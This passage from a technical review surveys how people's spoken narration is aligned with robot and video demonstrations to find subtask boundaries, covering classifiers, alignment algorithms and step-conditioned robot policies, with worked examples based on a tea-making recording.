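Asking people to narrate may also have affected how they demonstrated the task. Hand-guided demonstrations averaged 226 seconds when people were asked to narrate and 171 seconds when they weren't. When people did the task themselves instead of guiding the robot, the averages were 50 and 29 seconds. Each group had nine different people, so these differences could be due to who was in each group. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the share of time spent on errors.

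### Hearing subtasks and mistakes

Errors took up roughly a fifth of the hand-guided demonstrations. They included dropping an object, forgetting a step, struggling with the arm and deliberately trying a step again. Teachers who had agreed to narrate spoke less during errors, and more slowly and quietly on average, although the researchers had expected more emphatic speech. Annotators did hear surprise during 19% of error time, compared with 4% of the rest, and frustration during 15%, compared with 1%, but neither difference was statistically significant in such a small group. They heard no frustration among the unprompted teachers.

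Saran and colleagues then trained classifiers to decide, from one-second windows, whether a subtask or an error was under way. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) with recall R (the share of real cases that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The scores below are for hand-guided teaching by people asked to narrate.

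| Information given to the classifier | Subtasks, box | Subtasks, banana | Errors, box | Errors, banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always gives the same answer) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Speech categories labeled by people | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Measurements of pitch, loudness and timing | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Speech categories and measurements | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
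| Video | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Measurements and video | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The best scores may overstate how well a robot can detect a task's structure from a teacher's voice, because they depend on categories that people labeled, such as "frustration", "laughter" and "normal". Annotators attached these labels to subtasks and errors they had already identified, so the labels themselves may reveal where the subtasks and errors are. Teachers who narrated while doing the task themselves spoke during 42% of the time between subtasks, but annotators marked normal speech in less than 1% of it. A classifier could therefore learn that a label means a subtask without learning anything about how people sound.

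The measurements of pitch, loudness and timing are a fairer test. They beat the constant answer, so the sound of a voice carries some information about steps and mistakes. They did worse than video in all four hand-guided comparisons, and adding them to video raised the subtask scores slightly and lowered the error scores. The researchers used a general video model without adapting it to the tasks, so a better one might widen video's lead.

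None of these classifiers used the teachers' words, which might help more than the voice if a machine can recognize them. Google's speech recognition service had a word error rate of 59% in hand-guided demonstrations and 37% in the others, so the researchers relied on human transcripts. They compared how varied the vocabulary was and found no significant difference between subtasks and gaps, or between errors in the demonstrations and the rest. This comparison can't show whether teachers were naming steps, because two passages can be equally varied and mean different things.

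### Remarks that do not name a step

In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration*, the 11 participants also spoke while guiding a robot's arm, and the paper reports much more of what they said. They stacked blocks, poured objects out of cups and fitted shapes into holes. Many of their remarks were useful for teaching, but few would work as step names.

| Purpose of the remark | Example | Relation to the steps |
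|---|---|---|
| Summarize the task | "We're gonna put the figures, the cubes into its corresponding shape" | Covers many steps, all still to come |
| Mark a key pose | "hold here" | Picks out one moment within a step |
| Show how long to continue | "close close close close" | Four words for one movement |
| State a condition | "Once it's about in line with the hole" | Says when the next step may begin |
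| Warn of an error | "Make sure that when the gripper closes it's not gonna hit the table" | Describes something that should not happen |
| Report a failure | "Oop, bad grip." | Means that the last attempt did not count |
| Think aloud | "How do you even grab this?" | Comes before the person has chosen a step |
| Explore | "Okay, let's see how we can move these things." | Accompanies movement that is not part of the task |

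Starting a new segment at every remark would divide these demonstrations badly, but keeping only the step names would lose some of the best evidence about intention. "Oop, bad grip" shows that the person was aiming for a good grip and that the next movement is a repair. The exploring remarks show which movements to leave out of the robot's training.

The study is exploratory and doesn't count how often people made each kind of remark, so it can't show whether warnings are common or whether a few talkative participants made most of them. The researchers also told everyone to speak aloud. Judging by Saran and colleagues' results, people who are merely within earshot of a robot would say much less.

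### Operators who narrate for a dataset

More recent projects avoid much of this variety by using narration for a narrow purpose. In *REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025), operators used a robot arm to take apart and reassemble a board of pegs, gears and connectors. They named each action aloud and pressed a key to mark its boundaries. The dataset has 4,551 of these actions.

The key press records when the operator judged that one action had ended, which speech alone shows only roughly. But the operators had only four verbs to choose from (pick, insert, remove and place), because Sliwowski and colleagues wanted to reduce the mental effort of labeling while controlling the robot. Annotators later added labels for nine finer skills, including a "nudge" for freeing a stuck peg. An action that the operator had labeled simply "insert" could contain as many as ten of these smaller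 steps.

A small vocabulary also makes recognition errors easy to repair. The speech recognition software often transcribed the connector name "D-SUB" as "the sub", and a program could correct this because it had a list of every possible object. This repair wouldn't work for a teacher who is free to think aloud, because nobody could list everything the teacher might mention.

*SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. The operator wears a mechanical suit that records body movements, with or without a robot present, and talks into a headset. A language model uses the transcript and events in the motion data to propose where each subtask begins. A person then corrects the proposals.

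In 100 demonstrations of stacking crates, 327 of the model's 400 proposed boundaries fell within one second of the corrected ones. Correction took an average of 15 seconds per demonstration, compared with 37 seconds for labeling by hand. The accuracy is probably overstated, because the person making the corrections started from the model's proposals and may have let small errors stand. The test also excluded missed and extra boundaries. It combined speech with motion, so it is unknown how much the operator's words contributed.

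The operator had about 1,000 hours of experience, and every crate demonstration had the same five subtasks. The operator was thus close to the ideal speaker that the earlier systems assumed. Even so, Chen and colleagues could not show that the labels improved the robot's performance. Policies trained with the labels succeeded zero, one and two more times out of 20 on the three tasks, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

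Other developers divide demonstrations into subtasks without using the operator's narration. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes a fully automated pipeline in which a vision-language model divides robot videos into subtasks and writes the instructions. It places a boundary when the robot switches to a different object, when the type of action changes, or when a long pause seems to mark a new subgoal. These rules are consistent and easy to apply to a very large collection.

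A silent recording can leave out the reason for a pause. One person in the 2023 study stopped moving and explained, "I'm taking a pause to find out the right angle." A model given only the video could mark this mid-step pause as the end of a step.

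## Matching narration to moments in the recording

People announce a step before they start it, describe it once it is over, or mention it while doing something else. If a learner attaches each remark to whatever movement is under way, many of its labels will be wrong. Researchers have measured how often this happens and developed several ways to match each remark to the right movement.

### How far the words are from the action

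Damen and colleagues compared the time of each phrase in the EPIC-KITCHENS replay narration with the start and end times that crowdworkers marked for the same action. The phrase fell within the action in 57.4% of cases, before it in 18.5% and after it in 24.1%. Late phrases were more common than early ones because narrators had to recognize an action before they could name it, although they often anticipated their own actions.

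Most phrases were close to their action, within a quarter of its length. But the actions lasted only 3.7 seconds on average and followed each other quickly, so a short delay could put a phrase inside the wrong one. Damen and colleagues found that 30.6% of phrases fell inside a different action. Some of these may also have been inside their own action, because about a quarter of the marked actions overlapped another.

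Moltisanti, Fidler and Damen (2019), in *Action Recognition from Single Timestamp Supervision in Untrimmed Videos*, found that 55.8% of phrases in the same dataset began outside their action, whereas the figures above imply 42.6%. Neither paper explains the difference, but the most likely reason is that Moltisanti and colleagues used only four of the 32 participants, who supplied a quarter of the footage. Their selection contains about 9,000 of the 39,600 actions. For the overall figure to be 42.6%, about 39% of the remaining phrases would have to begin outside their action, which is quite possible. Phrases that began outside their action were 1.4 seconds away on average and 11.2 seconds away at most.

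Both measurements treat the crowdworkers' boundaries as correct. Suppose the tea-maker says "fill kettle" at second 12, while carrying the kettle to the sink, and the workers mark the filling from second 16 to second 34. Her phrase counts as four seconds early, even though she was on time if she thinks of carrying the kettle as part of filling it.

Narrators time their descriptions better when they can stop the video. Ego4D's annotators did this and gave each description a single timestamp. In *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?*, Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues (2023) turned these timestamps into segments by letting each description run until the next one. They checked a small subset by hand, without reporting its size, and found that segments were off by an average of 0.6 seconds at the start and 0.9 seconds at the end. Because the annotators were observers, these figures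 show how closely someone watching a video can time a visible movement. A demonstrator who talks while working can't pause the task to get the timing right.

*Contrastive Language Video Time Pre-training* (2024) starts each segment at a random moment between the previous description and the current one, and ends it at a random moment between the current one and the next. This is reasonable when descriptions come every few seconds. The tea-maker's two remarks are nine seconds apart, so the segment for "now the water" would begin, on average, four and a half seconds before she touched the kettle.

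Narration is much harder to match in online how-to videos. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, compared each spoken sentence with the picture in 80 of these videos, ten hours in total. Only 30% of the sentences described something visible in the video, and only 15% did so at the right time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video*, checked ten videos and found 30.1% and 21.9%, respectively. The 15% and 21.9% figures probably differ because ten videos is a small sample and "well aligned" is a matter of judgment.

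The other 70% includes greetings, remarks about how the food tastes and explanations of what will happen later. Some sentences name a step that isn't happening at that moment. For example, a cook who says "before putting the steak on the grill, we clean the grill" mentions the steak first, even though she cleans the grill before putting it on.

### Using the pictures to correct the times

One way to deal with a badly timed remark is to look nearby for movement that resembles other examples of the same action. Moltisanti and colleagues do this for the phrases in EPIC-KITCHENS. They start by giving each frame x a weight that depends on its distance from the phrase:

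g(x) = 1 ÷ [(1 + e^(s(x − c − w))) × (1 + e^(s(c − w − x)))]

This curve is a plateau centered on c, with a width of 2w and sides whose steepness depends on s. At first c is the time of the phrase and the plateau is three seconds wide. The algorithm then repeats two operations:

1. It trains a classifier to recognize each action from frames under the plateaus, relying at first on the frames that the classifier finds easiest.
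2. It runs the classifier over the video and looks for a stretch near each phrase that looks more like the named action than the current plateau does. If it finds one, it moves the plateau part of the way there and adjusts the width. A plateau can't move past the ones on either side of it.

This can work even when many of the times are wrong. If enough phrases about opening a fridge are matched to footage of someone opening a fridge, the classifier learns what that looks like and can find it in the other videos.

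Moltisanti and colleagues tested the resulting classifiers on 1,949 new clips showing 274 kinds of action. Training from the narration times gave an accuracy of 26.2%, compared with 36.0% for training from the crowdworkers' boundaries. Training from a single time near the middle of each action gave 32.5%. So about two-thirds of the 9.8-point gap came from misplaced times, and the rest from not knowing where each action started and ended. Moving the plateaus raised accuracy only from 25.2% to 26.2%.

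### Matching words to steps in a known order

If a system has a list of the steps, it can look for the moment when the speaker mentions each one. Zhukov, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-task weakly supervised learning from instructional videos*, did this for CrossTask, their collection of YouTube videos about cooking, car maintenance and home repairs. They took the list of steps for each task from wikiHow, a website of written instructions, and corrected it by hand. For 18 tasks, annotators marked where each step occurs in each video so the researchers could check the results.

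The videos follow these lists only loosely. On average, a video leaves out 31% of the steps, and 72% of the footage shows no listed step at all. The algorithm nevertheless assumes that every step occurs and that the steps come in the listed order:

1. It converts each step name, and each short window of the subtitles, into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
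2. It computes the similarity S(t, k) between window t and step k, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
3. It finds the assignment of steps to windows with the highest total similarity, among those that include every step and keep them in order.

Checking every possible assignment would take too long, so the third stage uses dynamic programming, which builds the best answer from the best answers to smaller problems. Leaving aside windows that belong to no step, the rule is:

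V(t, k) = S(t, k) + the larger of V(t − 1, k) and V(t − 1, k − 1)

V(t, k) is the best total for the first t windows if window t belongs to step k. Window t − 1 must belong to step k or step k − 1. The algorithm fills in a table of these values from the first window to the last, then traces the best path backward. Sharma and colleagues use the same ordering rule when they look for boundaries and train a policy at the same time.

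The order of the steps helps when the narrator mentions a step other than the one under way. Suppose the tea-maker is recording a how-to video and says, "I'll fill the kettle in a minute, but first I need a cup," and later, "now the water." The wording of the first remark best matches "fill kettle." But getting a cup comes first on the list, and she doesn't mention a cup again, so the best assignment that keeps the list's order matches the first remark to the cup and the second to the kettle.

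This procedure produces an interval for each step, with an average length of nine seconds. When Zhukov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the steps, they did not let it place a step outside that step's interval. However, the intervals' average intersection over union with the true steps was only 7.9%, and 61% of the true steps lay entirely outside them.

Training on the intervals still improved the system's accuracy. When it had to pick one moment for each step in new videos, without access to the narration, its choice fell inside the true step 22.4% of the time, compared with 17% when the researchers trained it without the narration intervals. Spacing the steps evenly through the video gave 9.7%, and training on the annotators' boundaries gave 31.6%. The intervals probably helped because the correct ones repeatedly show the same movement, while the wrong ones show many different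 things, so the classifier can learn the movement despite the errors.

This is useful for learning what filling a kettle usually looks like, but much less useful for finding when a particular person started filling theirs, because the interval for any single video is more likely to miss the step than to overlap it.

### Adding order, duration and appearance

Fried and colleagues used the same videos and narration intervals to measure how much narration contributes to segmentation. Their *hidden semi-Markov model* treats a video as a sequence of regions, each of which is either one step or background (footage that shows no listed step). The model is "hidden" because the region labels are unknown during training, and "semi-Markov" because it represents how long each region lasts. It has three parts.

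The first part covers order. If the regions have labels r₁, …, rₙ, their probability depends only on which label follows which:

P(r₁, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | rₙ₋₁)

For duration, each label has its own average length λ, and the probability that a region lasts d seconds follows a Poisson distribution:

P(d) = λᵈ e^(−λ) ÷ d!

The last part covers what each second looks and sounds like. Other neural networks summarize the movement, objects and sounds in each second as 300 numbers, xₜ. The model assumes that these numbers cluster around an average μ for the current label, with the same spread Σ for all labels:

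xₜ ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

Multiplying the three parts gives the probability of the whole video under one segmentation. Training sums this probability over all possible segmentations, again with dynamic programming, and adjusts the model to maximize the total, so nobody has to label where each step begins.

The researchers then added information one piece at a time. To add the order of steps, they allowed each step to lead only to the next one on the list, with or without background in between. To add narration, they stopped the model from placing a step outside its narration interval during training. They did not use these intervals when testing on new videos.

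The main score is step-label accuracy, the share of seconds that the model labels with the correct step, counting only seconds when a listed step is under way. Step recall is the share of steps for which one chosen moment falls inside the true step.

| Information used | Step-label accuracy | Step recall | Accuracy over all seconds, including background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order and equal lengths, ignoring the video | 8.1% | 12.2% | 55.6% |
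| Video and order | 8.3% | 7.3% | 55.5% |
| Video and narration | 9.6% | 8.5% | 65.7% |
| Video, order and narration | 15.9% | 17.2% | 61.2% |
| Video with every second labeled in training | 49.4% | 28.7% | 60.5% |

The last column is a poor guide, because a program that always answers "background" would score 71.9%. On the other two measures, a model given the video and the order did no better than the baseline that ignores the video. Adding narration, which nobody had cleaned up or labeled by hand, nearly doubled the model's step-label accuracy and more than doubled its recall.

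Even with narration, the model named the correct step in only about one second out of six. Narration closed less than a fifth of the gap between knowing only the order of the steps and having every second labeled (7.6 of 41.1 percentage points). The row for video and narration doesn't measure the effect of speech alone, because the narration intervals already depend on the order of the steps.

With neither order nor narration, the model had a recall of 10.6% and a step-label accuracy of 28.8%. The accuracy is higher than the result with both, but the comparison is misleading because the model treated most of the background as steps, and the researchers used the true labels to decide which of its unnamed groups counted as which step.

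Fried and colleagues also gave the model a summary of the words spoken within about two seconds of each moment, in both training and testing. Step-label accuracy rose from 15.9% to 17.9%, and from 49.4% to 53.2% for the model trained with full labels. So the words helped a little even when the model had learned from correct examples of every step. Removing the part of the model that tracks how long steps usually last raised the 15.9% to 17.0%, so that information did not help here.

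The amount of data mattered more. With 30 training videos per task, the accuracy of step labels fell to 5.6% when using both order and narration. A robotics group may have no more than 30 demonstrations of a task, although its recordings should contain far less chat and background than a YouTube video.

The "correct" steps in all these tests come from an edited wikiHow list. If a presenter divides pancake-making differently, she is counted as wrong, or as showing background, wherever her steps depart from the list. The scores therefore measure how well narration helps to find a standard set of steps. The presenter's own steps could be easier or harder to find.

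### Networks that learn the alignment

Han and colleagues dropped the assumption that speakers describe their actions in the order they perform them, because many speakers in their videos didn't. Their *temporal alignment network* takes 64 seconds of video and the sentences spoken during that time. It calculates how well each sentence matches each second, and separately estimates whether a sentence describes anything visible. A longer stretch of video helps because nearby sentences and events can show what an unclear remark refers to.

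The network has to learn this from badly timed speech. In the first stage of training, Han and colleagues treat the spoken times as correct, so the network learns to match each sentence with the seconds in which the speaker said it. They train a second network in the same way, but this one processes the video and the sentences separately and only compares them at the end. The two networks then correct the labels together:

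1. Each network slides a window over the video and picks the place where the sentence matches best. The window is as long as the spoken sentence.
2. If the two windows overlap, the sentence gets a new time that covers both. If they don't, it keeps its original time.
3. The half of the sentences with the best matches count as visible in the video, and the rest count as unrelated to it.
4. Training continues with the corrected labels.

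Two networks could learn to agree on a useless answer, such as always picking the same moment. To prevent this, slowly changing copies of the networks produce the corrected labels.

Han and colleagues tested the network on their 80 videos, using only the sentences that people had matched to a stretch of video. An answer was correct if the second that the network chose as the best match for a sentence fell inside that stretch. An earlier model that looked at only about three seconds at a time scored 31.3%. The new network scored 45.8% after the first stage and 49.4% after the second stage. Most of the gain came before the labels were corrected, from training the network to consider a longer stretch of video.

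Li and colleagues first improved the text. They transcribed the videos again with better speech recognition, then had the language model Llama 2 turn the transcripts into short descriptions of steps. To estimate when each step happened, they found the spoken sentences that most resembled its description and used the times of those sentences. A network trained on these estimates then used the video to correct them.

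Their system scored 71.6% on Han and colleagues' test. It scored 46.4% on HT-Step, a harder test in which the system must find wikiHow steps that may be out of order or missing from the video. The best earlier system scored 37.4% on HT-Step.

A comparison by Li and colleagues shows that even badly timed speech is a useful starting point. When they estimated when each step happened by comparing the step descriptions directly with the video, the score on HT-Step was 36.5%, and further training on corrected times raised it only to 36.9%. When they estimated the times through the speech, the score started at 36.0% and rose to 43.7%. The speech provided a separate source of evidence, whereas the direct method, they suggest, left the network with little to learn except how to reproduce its initial matches.

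Rewriting the transcript makes it much easier to match to the recording but less useful as evidence of the speaker's intentions. Llama 2 was instructed to summarize the main actions and leave out conversational sentences. In a manual check, the share of sentences describing something visible rose from 30.1% to 60.6%. But the rewrite could easily drop a remark such as "Oop, bad grip", and the language model now partly determines how the task is divided into steps.

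### Alignment in 2026

The scores above are at least two years old and don't show what current models can do. More recent work needs less human labeling and uses alignment for other purposes. *HiERO-StepG @ Ego4D Step Grounding Challenge* (2026) describes a system that finds the start and end of a step from a written description, without training on labeled steps. It groups actions that tend to have similar narrations, forces the steps into order and then adjusts their boundaries. The groups reflect how people generally talk about these actions, so they may not match how a particular person planned them.

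*RECIPE* (2026) uses alignment to train a model that writes plans. It compares each step of a proposed plan with narration from 1.2 million how-to videos and bases the reward on how similar their sentence vectors are. A language model first rewrote the narration as captions, so the reward favors plans that fit a cleaned-up version of what people said.

Current models still depend on speech being in sync with the picture. *Omni2Web* (2026) tests models on narrated videos about building websites. In a 300-example experiment, shifting the speech relative to the picture substantially reduced how much of the instructions two models recovered. In another comparison, models received video frames and a written transcript, with or without the time of each passage. The times mainly helped the models identify which part of the page an instruction referred to, presumably because a remark like "make this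 bigger" is hard to interpret without knowing what was on the screen at the time.

### Finding the movement without finding the step

Most of the scores above come from tests in which the system only has to pick one moment inside the marked segment. *Learning to Localize Actions in Instructional Videos with LLM-Based Multi-Pathway Text-Video Alignment* (2024) uses the same kind of measure. Zhukov and colleagues chose it partly because people don't always agree on where an action begins and ends. That is a fair reason, but under this measure a system can score highly by finding the right movement, even if it gets the step's boundaries wrong.

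The difference matters in the tea recording, where a good alignment system would probably match "now the water" to seconds 16 to 34, when the tea-maker is filling the kettle. For each of her three possible decompositions, the table compares this stretch with the step that includes filling the kettle.

| Decomposition | Step that contains the filling | Intersection over union with seconds 16–34 | Does second 25 count as correct? |
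|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals | 10–52 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Gather first | 16–40 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Clean counter | 10–40 | 0.60 | Yes |

A system that picks second 25 gets full marks whichever plan she had. A stricter test would compare the whole stretch with the true step, but that would require knowing which of the three steps was the true one.

Some tests check the whole segment. Han and colleagues ran their network on videos of people making breakfast, with a list of the actions in each video. Without any training on these videos, it labeled 65.1% of the frames correctly, and its segments had an average intersection over union of 50.6% with the annotated ones. The result is respectable, but the list already defined what counted as an action, and annotators had decided where each one began and ended.

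The segments in an automatically aligned dataset can be even less informative. Li and colleagues used their system to build a training set of about four million steps. They started each step's segment at the best-matching moment and made all the segments the same length. A model can learn what a step looks like from these segments, but the end times don't indicate when anyone finished.

Correcting the time of a remark can also throw away evidence. The tea-maker's "now the water" counted against the gather-first decomposition because she said it at second 10, where that decomposition has no boundary. An alignment system would treat the six seconds between her remark and the running water as an error and move the label to second 16, where the gather-first decomposition does have a boundary. A learner given only the corrected time would then have evidence for the decomposition that her original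 timing made less likely. Keeping both times in the dataset would avoid this.

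## Training robot policies on step descriptions

Alignment methods for video locate each step by comparing words with images. Robot demonstrations also record actions, so a learner can test the boundaries between steps by training a small policy for each step and checking how well it predicts the actions assigned to that step. If a boundary is in the wrong place, one of the policies has to fit actions that belong to a neighboring step.

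### Step names in order, without boundaries

This approach grew out of work that used step names without any demonstrations. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave a learner an ordered list of step names, or *policy sketch*, for each task. The learner trains one small policy for each name and uses it wherever that name appears. In a crafting game, for example, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", so they share that policy. When a policy outputs a stop signal, control passes to the next one on the list.

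The learner works by trial and error and gets a reward only when it finishes the whole task. Nobody tells it what "get wood" means, and replacing the phrase with "step 7" in every sketch would make no difference. The names only show which tasks share a step, so people have to use them consistently. If the tea-maker used "the water" to mean filling the kettle one day and pouring from it the next, one small policy would have to learn both.

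*TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) applied sketches to demonstrations. Each recording comes with an ordered list of its steps, but the list doesn't mark where each step starts or ends. TACO aligns the list with the recording and trains the step policies at the same time, instead of aligning first and then training a policy on each segment. It considers every possible placement of the boundaries, weights each placement by how well the policies predict the recorded actions given those boundaries, and improves the policies using all the placements.

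In one test, a simulated robot arm had to press the digits of a PIN. With 1,000 or more demonstrations, TACO's policies finished more tasks than policies trained on the true boundaries. Shiarlis and colleagues think this is because TACO trains each step's policy on a wider range of examples. Two versions of the align-first method labeled 90% and 93% of moments with the correct digit, but the policies trained on those labels finished no tasks. The researchers attribute a similar weakness on a simpler navigation task to errors near boundaries. The scene looks almost the same just before and after a boundary, but the correct action is different, so a small error in the boundary trains a policy to respond in contradictory ways.

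### The probability of a demonstration

Sharma and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead of fixed step names, and needed those sentences for only some of the demonstrations. Their controller generates a description of each step from the goal and the earlier descriptions. Their executor then carries out the step and outputs STOP to end it.

Suppose a demonstration has descriptions τ₁, …, τₘ, and the alignment α assigns each action to one of them. Let C stand for the controller's probabilities and E for the executor's. The probability of the demonstration is proportional to a product with one term for each segment j:

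P(actions, descriptions, α) ∝ ∏ⱼ [ C(τⱼ | goal, τ₁, …, τⱼ₋₁) × E(actions in segment j | τⱼ) × E(STOP | τⱼ, segment j) ]

The executor's probabilities also depend on what the robot sees and has done since the segment began. The formula leaves out how the environment responds to actions, because the policy does not control that.

If the list of descriptions is fixed, the controller's part is the same wherever the boundaries fall, so only the executor's part matters for placing them. The best placement comes from dynamic programming, much as in the alignment of subtitles with steps. Let best(i, j) be the highest probability for the first i actions when they cover the first j descriptions. Then:

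best(i, j) = the largest value, over all k < i, of best(k, j − 1) × E(actions k + 1 to i | τⱼ)

Here k is the last action before step j begins. The algorithm works forward through the recording, trying every possible k and keeping the best. Computation grows in proportion to n² × m for n actions and m descriptions. Sharma and colleagues print this version as pseudocode, and it omits the STOP term.

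### Six actions and two descriptions

This example uses six actions from the tea recording and the tea-maker's two remarks, "getting a cup" and "now the water". The first two rows give invented values for the executor's probability of each action if it is following a given remark. The last two rows give the results of the calculation.

| | 1. Take cup | 2. Put cup down | 3. Carry kettle to sink | 4. Fill kettle | 5. Carry kettle back | 6. Wipe counter |
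|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under "getting a cup" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability under "now the water" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| best(i, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| best(i, 2) | – | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The row for best(i, 1) multiplies the probabilities under "getting a cup" from left to right. For best(4, 2), the boundary could come after action 1, 2 or 3:

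- After action 1: 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.01
- After action 2: 0.25 × (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05
- After action 3: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

The largest value is 0.05, so it goes in the table. For all six actions, the five possible boundaries give 0.0008, 0.004, 0.002, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The best boundary comes after action 2, when the cup is on the counter.

The STOP term can change this answer. Suppose the executor for "getting a cup" gives STOP a probability of 0.3 after action 3 and 0.1 after any other action. The boundary after action 2 then scores 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.0004, and the one after action 3 scores 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006. The boundary therefore moves to when the kettle reaches the sink, as in the gather-first decomposition. Her words and movements are the same in both cases, so the change comes only from what the executor has learned about when a step of that name usually ends.

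Sharma and colleagues keep only the best placement in each round, while TACO keeps them all. Without the STOP term, the probabilities of the five placements add up to 0.0073, and those that put action 3, carrying the kettle, under "getting a cup" add up to 0.0025. A method that weighted every placement by its probability would therefore assign carrying the kettle to "getting a cup" with a weight of 34%.

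If she never says "getting a cup", only one description is left, so there is no boundary and all six actions are assigned to "now the water". Their probability is 0.00016, one twenty-fifth of what it was with both remarks. That drop could indicate that something is missing, but the algorithm only compares placements with each other, and now there is only one. The executor then learns that taking a cup from the cupboard is part of the response to "now the water".

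A missing remark can also move a boundary to the wrong place. Suppose that she makes a third remark, "wiping up", and that the probabilities under it are 0.1 for each of the first three actions, 0.2 for the next two and 0.6 for the wiping. With all three remarks, the best boundaries come after actions 2 and 5, with a probability of 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.012. If "now the water" is missing, "getting a cup" and "wiping up" have to share the kettle between them:

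| Boundary after action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00012 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

The boundary falls after action 3, so the executor learns to carry a kettle when someone says "getting a cup" and to fill it when someone says "wiping up". The gather-first decomposition also has a boundary there, so someone looking only at the output could mistake a missing remark for a sign of a different plan.

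### Segmenting, labeling and updating

In the example, the executor's probabilities were given. In practice, the executor has to learn them from segments, and finding the segments requires an executor. Sharma and colleagues get around this by repeating three operations until the results are good enough:

1. **Segment.** Use the current executor to find the best boundaries in every demonstration.
2. **Label.** For demonstrations that came without descriptions, have another network write one for each segment. It reads the goal, the actions in that segment and the actions in the next one.
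3. **Update.** Train the controller, the executor and the labeling network on the new segments and labels.

An untrained executor would place the first boundaries almost at random, so the researchers use a hidden Markov model for the first round. It sorts the actions into three unnamed groups and places a boundary wherever the group changes. The model receives no words, but its segmentation matched the planner's true steps in ALFRED for 87.9% of actions.

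That accuracy shows how much easier ALFRED is than a real kitchen. Its planner's steps mostly alternate between walking somewhere and handling something, which use different actions. This probably explains why a model with three groups can find most of the boundaries between steps.

The labels also came partly from the planner. People had written navigation instructions such as "turn to the right twice", which are useless in a kitchen with a different layout. Sharma and colleagues replaced these with phrases such as "Find the knife", taking the object's name from the planner's records. The training labels were therefore closer to the true plan than what people had written.

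### Boundaries compared with more labels

Sharma and colleagues trained several versions of their policy on about 21,000 demonstrations. They counted a subtask as correct if the predicted actions exactly matched the recorded ones, and did not check which object in the image the policy selected.

| Training | Subtasks correct |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the demonstrations have descriptions | 56% |
| All demonstrations have descriptions | 58% |
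| True boundaries supplied | 65% |
| A tenth have descriptions, and the rest are left out | 52% |
| A tenth have descriptions, and the networks start without pretraining on text | 49% |

Ten times as many descriptions added two percentage points. The true step boundaries added seven if that version had all the descriptions, or nine if it had a tenth of them; the paper doesn't specify which. The larger gain from boundaries suggests that a team with a small annotation budget should consider marking boundaries in the demonstrations it has already described before describing more.

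However, extra descriptions may help more when tasks are more varied than ALFRED's. ALFRED has only eight kinds of subtask, so 2,000 described demonstrations already show each kind many times. People in real homes do a much wider range of things.

The scores also measure prediction from recorded situations, which is easier than acting. When the policies acted in the simulator, the version with all the descriptions completed 53% of subtasks, and a policy with only the overall goal completed 25%. The version with a tenth of the descriptions completed no whole tasks by itself, 16.1% with a separate navigation system, and 40.4% with a planner that knew the layout of the rooms.

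Dividing the task helped mostly with the long walks. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every walk with a single "teleport" action, which cut the average demonstration from 50 actions to nine. The full method then succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the policy without steps. Step descriptions may therefore do little for a short job in one place, even if the demonstrator had clear steps in mind.

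### Naming the next step and then acting on it

The same division of labor appears in later robot models that work from camera images. *RT-H* (2024) describes very short movements, with phrases such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". The model first predicts the phrase and then the action:

P(action, phrase | image, task) = P(phrase | image, task) × P(action | image, task, phrase)

The first factor is a controller and the second is an executor. This controller sees the current image, whereas the one in Sharma and colleagues' formula reads only text and will plan to slice a bowl if asked to. This formula also drops their stop signal, because the controller can choose a new phrase whenever the image changes.

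*π0.5* (2025), an earlier model in the same family as π0.7, predicts a subtask the size of one household step, such as "pick up the cutting board", and then a short run of movements to carry it out. One model does both, and it chooses the subtask again each time it plans a new run of movements. Its training data include step labels as well as spoken instructions from people supervising the robot.

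*Hi Robot* (2025) splits the work between an upper and a lower model so that the upper one can respond to open-ended requests. According to *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026), the upper model learns from labeled demonstrations and artificial conversations, and the lower one learns from robot demonstrations.

All three designs train the controller to predict the labels in the dataset, so the training can't show whether the demonstrator divided the task differently from the labels, as with ActMem.

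### Four descriptions of the same segment

DeMiAn, the system in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, tests what a description should contain. Kim and colleagues kept the demonstrations and the segments the same and changed only the text. A vision-language model described each segment in four ways:

- *Physical motion* covers how the arm, the gripper and the object move.
- *Scene composition* lists the room, the fixtures and the visible objects.
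- *Arm pose* gives the position of the arm and the state of the gripper.
- *Reasoning* explains what the action is for, what came before and what should come next.

They then trained a separate policy on each kind of description, using an open version of π0.5, and compared each with a policy trained only on the short task instruction. No kind was best on every task. On 17 simulated kitchen tasks, the instruction-only policy succeeded 44% of the time and the best single kind, physical motion, reached 46%. Motion descriptions raised success at closing a toaster oven door from 60% to 74%, while reasoning lowered it to 40%. In another simulator, reasoning worked best for placing one object next to another, succeeding 33% of the time compared with 25% for the instruction alone.

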